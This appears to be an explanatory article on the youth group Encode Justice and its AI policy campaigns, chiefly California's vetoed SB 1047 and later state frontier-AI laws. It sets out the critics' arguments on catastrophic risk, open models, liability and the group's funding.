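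Drago was more hopeful about one part of the international agenda, telling the South China Morning Post that the United States and China had both been open to dialogue on "potentially catastrophic risks" and that the subject was "probably primed for international cooperation". His view is compatible with Revanur's caution, since two governments can talk for years without accepting inspectors. Revanur welcomed China's interest but saw tensions between its values and the group's.

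She told Quach that the platform was also "a to-do list for us". Encode was still citing the platform in February 2025, when it called that month's Paris AI summit a "missed opportunity".

### Where the demands stand in late 2026

The clearest movement has been in American state laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047. SB 53 requires companies that build frontier models to publish safety protocols, and it protects whistleblowers. Employees can also report dangers to the state through a secure channel, including dangers from models their company uses only internally. Encode co-sponsored the bill, and Revanur told Qureshi that Encode's negotiators had fought to keep internal use in the text. They gave up a requirement for third-party audits. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans, although Revanur conceded that many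 companies were already writing them voluntarily.

In late May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed an AI safety bill that included the third-party audits California had dropped. Revanur spoke about the bill a day after the vote, before the governor had decided whether to sign it. OpenAI had opposed the audits in California but backed the Illinois bill. Liability proposals have had less success, and Revanur said the word alone seemed to be "politically toxic".

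Encode has spent much of its effort in Congress opposing attempts to override state AI laws. Those attempts had failed by late May 2026, and Revanur told Qureshi that opponents of an override would not negotiate unless Congress offered something stronger than the existing state laws. She wanted a federal framework that went beyond the California and Illinois bills and gave enough resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models.

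Encode contributed directly to some of these results, but its involvement does not mean that AI 2030 led to them. Revanur credits SB 53 to the groundwork laid by SB 1047 and to an expert commission that the governor convened after the veto, and does not mention the platform.

There is less to report elsewhere. JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies* reports European action on deepfakes in August 2026. In a declaration published by The Elders in March 2026, Robinson, Bengio and others were still urging governments to act together on AI and insisting that the United Nations had an essential role.

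| Demand | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deepfakes | Encode helped to criminalise the sharing of deepfake pornography; the European Commission has tightened oversight of AI companies | Qureshi; JURIST |
| Independent audits for discrimination | The Illinois bill requires third-party audits, but as part of a frontier safety law | Qureshi |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | No treaty in force; the March declaration warns that militaries are putting commercial AI into weapons too early | The Elders |
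| Global authority | None exists; the UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and OpenAI has called for an international body | JURIST; Qureshi |
| Frontier AI rules in US states | SB 53 and the RAISE Act are law; the Illinois legislature passed its audit bill in May | Qureshi |
| Frontier AI rules in Congress | By late May 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws; Encode wanted a federal framework stronger than those laws | Qureshi |

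## Critics on both sides and the fight over SB 1047

Few critics attacked Encode Justice by name. The AI ethics side's main statements against talk of catastrophe do not mention the group, and neither do most attacks on SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill it co-sponsored in 2024. The clearest exception is Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, who complained about the allies the group recruited for the bill. Most other critics objected to positions that Encode Justice shared with larger organisations, and they usually targeted those organisations.

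### Catastrophe and present harms

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), whose authors include Luke Thorburn of King's College London, describes each side's complaints about the other. People on the AI ethics side complained that researchers who had spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled for attention and funding. Some had lost their jobs for raising the subject, often at companies that now invest heavily in the AI safety side's concerns. The ethics side also thought talk of extinction distracted regulators, academics and funders from harm that was already happening.

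They also thought companies gained from such talk. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and the same warnings can help companies shape regulation in their favour. Campaigners could therefore serve corporate interests without intending to, and this version of the charge fits a student group best.

The AI safety side replied that its critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Thorburn and his co-authors trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. One side thinks it eventually will if development continues, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Encode Justice could partly avoid that disagreement because its main examples were about misuse rather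 than loss of control.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) put the ethics-side critics' case to governments. Twelve organisations and experts, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed it on 1 November at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a week after Encode Justice's licensing letter. They wanted governments to address well-established harms first instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models, and argued that doing so was "critical groundwork" for handling later risks. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI would concentrate power further.

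Their requests were close to those in the licensing letter and AI 2030. They wanted independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability, redress for injured people, and regulators who could impose sanctions. The two sides differed mainly over what should come first.

Encode Justice answered that governments did not have to choose. In August 2024, Gandhi called for a "both/and" approach in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter to members of Congress. The group had earlier made the same point by rejecting a "false choice". Some of its demands do serve both purposes. A regulator with staff who can test a model could check it for both racial bias and the ability to help with bioweapons, and liability gives a company a reason to avoid either. Other demands serve only one purpose. Monitoring large stocks of chips would not have detected COMPAS, and auditing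 hiring software for discrimination does not address weapons.

SB 1047 fell into the second group. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and job loss (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Gandhi conceded that the bill did not address immediate harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, and said other laws should.

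The bill's author, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, had a better answer about the legislature's time. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) explained that the legislature usually considers bills one by one. He listed nine others from that session, on subjects such as deepfakes, political advertising and automated decisions. More than 50 AI bills had started the session and about 30 were still alive. The legislature evidently had time for other AI bills alongside SB 1047, since Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 that September, according to From the New World, a newsletter whose writer opposed SB 1047.

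It is less clear that a small youth group had time for other issues. CalMatters' *Sunny Gandhi*, a record of Gandhi's legislative testimony, lists two appearances in the 2023–24 session, both on SB 1047. Colleagues may have covered other bills, and Gandhi wrote that the group was still working on deepfake pornography, civil liberties and military AI. But its most prominent lobbying that year was for SB 1047, which would not have regulated the risk scores used in courtrooms.

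The charge that such laws suit big AI companies is weak in the case of SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came round after amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose writer backed the bill. The charge better fits the licence that Encode Justice proposed in 2023. Wiener pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recommended licensing, and a rich company can afford a licence more easily than a new rival can. Wiener called that approach "overly invasive", so by 2024 Encode Justice was co-sponsoring a bill whose author rejected the group's earlier proposal.

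### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using more than $10 million and at least a set amount of computing power. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

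The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered deaths or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

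A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary.
2. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
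3. From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

The bill also protected whistleblowers, required large computing centres to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Developers could decide to release a model without official approval, but they could have to defend that decision in court later. This made the bill milder than the 2023 licence, though its ban on dangerous releases made it stricter than AI 2030.

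The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Encode Justice as one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Co-sponsors in California are outside organisations that help to shape a bill. Revanur told Qureshi that her group was present at many of the negotiations. Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute and supposes that the Center for AI Safety supplied the technical expertise. Encode Justice's most visible contribution was to testify, write to the press and bring in allies, which Revanur recalled as "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors".

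In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Ball objected that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, who knew little about catastrophic risk and in some cases dismissed it. He thought they would back anything that hurt AI, and he feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He had some grounds for this. Even Astral Codex Ten says the union's letter to the governor read as though its concern was voice copying and lost jobs, although a later open letter from artists showed more interest in catastrophic risk.

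When Qureshi raised a similar worry in 2026, Revanur accepted that a broad coalition could dilute its purpose. But she said Encode kept "bright lines" about what it would support, and that such alliances had helped it block attempts in Congress to override state laws. Ball wanted supporters to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. His advice turned out to be fairly good, since California enacted the last two in SB 53 a year later.

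### Open models and other people's crimes

Accelerationists, trade groups and some Democrats objected most strongly to the bill's effect on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. Lofgren argued that developers would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them, and that smaller companies would then lose access to systems they could not afford to build. In a Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI".

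Opponents had found flaws in earlier drafts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that under the 16 May version, a developer could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. By August, Gandhi could reply that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial fine-tuning. Mozilla, with the open-model developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, had complained that "reasonable assurance" was open-ended. The final bill replaced it with "reasonable care", the familiar test in negligence law.

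Lofgren also worried about a "kill switch", arguing that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could turn off. The shutdown rule in the final text covered only models the developer still controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded.

The sponsors' reply on open models was incomplete. The safety protocol had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which can cost far less than $10 million. A company that has published its model can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it sold access through its own servers, so it would have found it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, and she saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass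 casualties. Her position was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now. Revanur told Qureshi in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had created a broad sense that AI was a big deal, particularly for cybersecurity.

The dispute over liability was partly about whom the law can reach. A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith but said it still "regulates model development instead of misuse". Astral Codex Ten answered that a terrorist group that adapts a model for an attack will not comply with California's regulations, so a rule has to bind the company that built the model. This argument is persuasive for weapons and less so for ordinary fraud or defamation, which the bill did not cover.

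*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, went further. It said developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model could never cause serious damage, and that the regulator could block research. The article criticized an earlier draft of the bill. The final version required only reasonable care and gave no agency a veto over research.

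Critics also predicted that companies would leave California. Gandhi replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. In the CalMatters opinion piece *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* (2024), he accused the industry of "crying wolf" and described effective accelerationists as "tech zealots". But his point about doing business in the state does not answer Lofgren, who had also warned that companies might stay and withhold products, as Meta had recently done with some advanced models in Europe.

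### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Astral Codex Ten gives the votes as 49–15 and 29–9, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly votes in favour. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

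Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first reason as one nobody held, since opponents had wanted small models left alone. It blamed Newsom's decision on his wealthy allies in technology, but offered no direct evidence that they influenced it. The second reason had more support. The AI ethics side had always wanted roughly this, to judge a system by what it decides and about whom, and Encode Justice had begun by working on software that makes decisions about people. It was still a weak reason to reject this bill, because rules for courts and employers do not stop someone from building a weapon.

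Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. Gandhi called the veto disappointing and said the bill had energised young leaders across the country (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

### The money

In his Pirate Wires article, Ball blamed effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good and has put large sums into reducing existential risk. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He added that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services. Hendrycks later announced plans to give up his stake. Neither Ball's article nor Reason's mentions Encode Justice.

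The sponsors listed supporters well beyond that movement. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes their tally, which includes several large unions, the National Organization for Women, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 100 youth leaders.

InfluenceWatch profiled Encode Justice by name and made almost the opposite charge. It stressed the "left-leaning" Omidyar Network and Revanur's time as a campaign intern for the Democratic congresswoman Cori Bush, and said the group wanted "governance and censorship" of AI. "Censorship" is an exaggeration, since the group's platform asked governments to protect free speech and anonymity, though it also asked companies to limit deepfakes.

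None of the group's named funders is among the donors critics usually have in mind. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, lists the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. However, InfluenceWatch's list of the group's funders dates from October 2023 and includes unnamed individuals, so it does not rule out other funding, especially after that date. There is also a link through staff, as Nathan Calvin, who spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on the day of the veto, was Encode's general counsel by the following year.

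Suspicion about Encode's backers resurfaced in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed the group and Calvin. Encode had already filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring and was negotiating SB 53 at the time. Qureshi reports that OpenAI called this "routine litigation". Revanur feared intimidation, although she also said publicly that it was reasonable for OpenAI to be concerned about collusion.

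### Whom the group spoke for

Encode Justice claimed in 2024 to represent "millions of young people", but it had no mandate from them. Gandhi made a more defensible claim in CalMatters when he argued that his generation would inherit the results of today's decisions and deserved a say in them. His claim would be true even if most young people disagreed with him.

He cited polls as evidence of wider support, telling the members of Congress that 77% of likely Californian voters backed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten reports a smaller majority, 62% to 25%, in a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together. That is still a large majority, and the blog reports strong support among young people. But support for one bill after a short description falls far short of authority to speak for a generation.

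By 2026 Revanur had given up the larger claim, telling Qureshi that it had not been true even of the old volunteer network.
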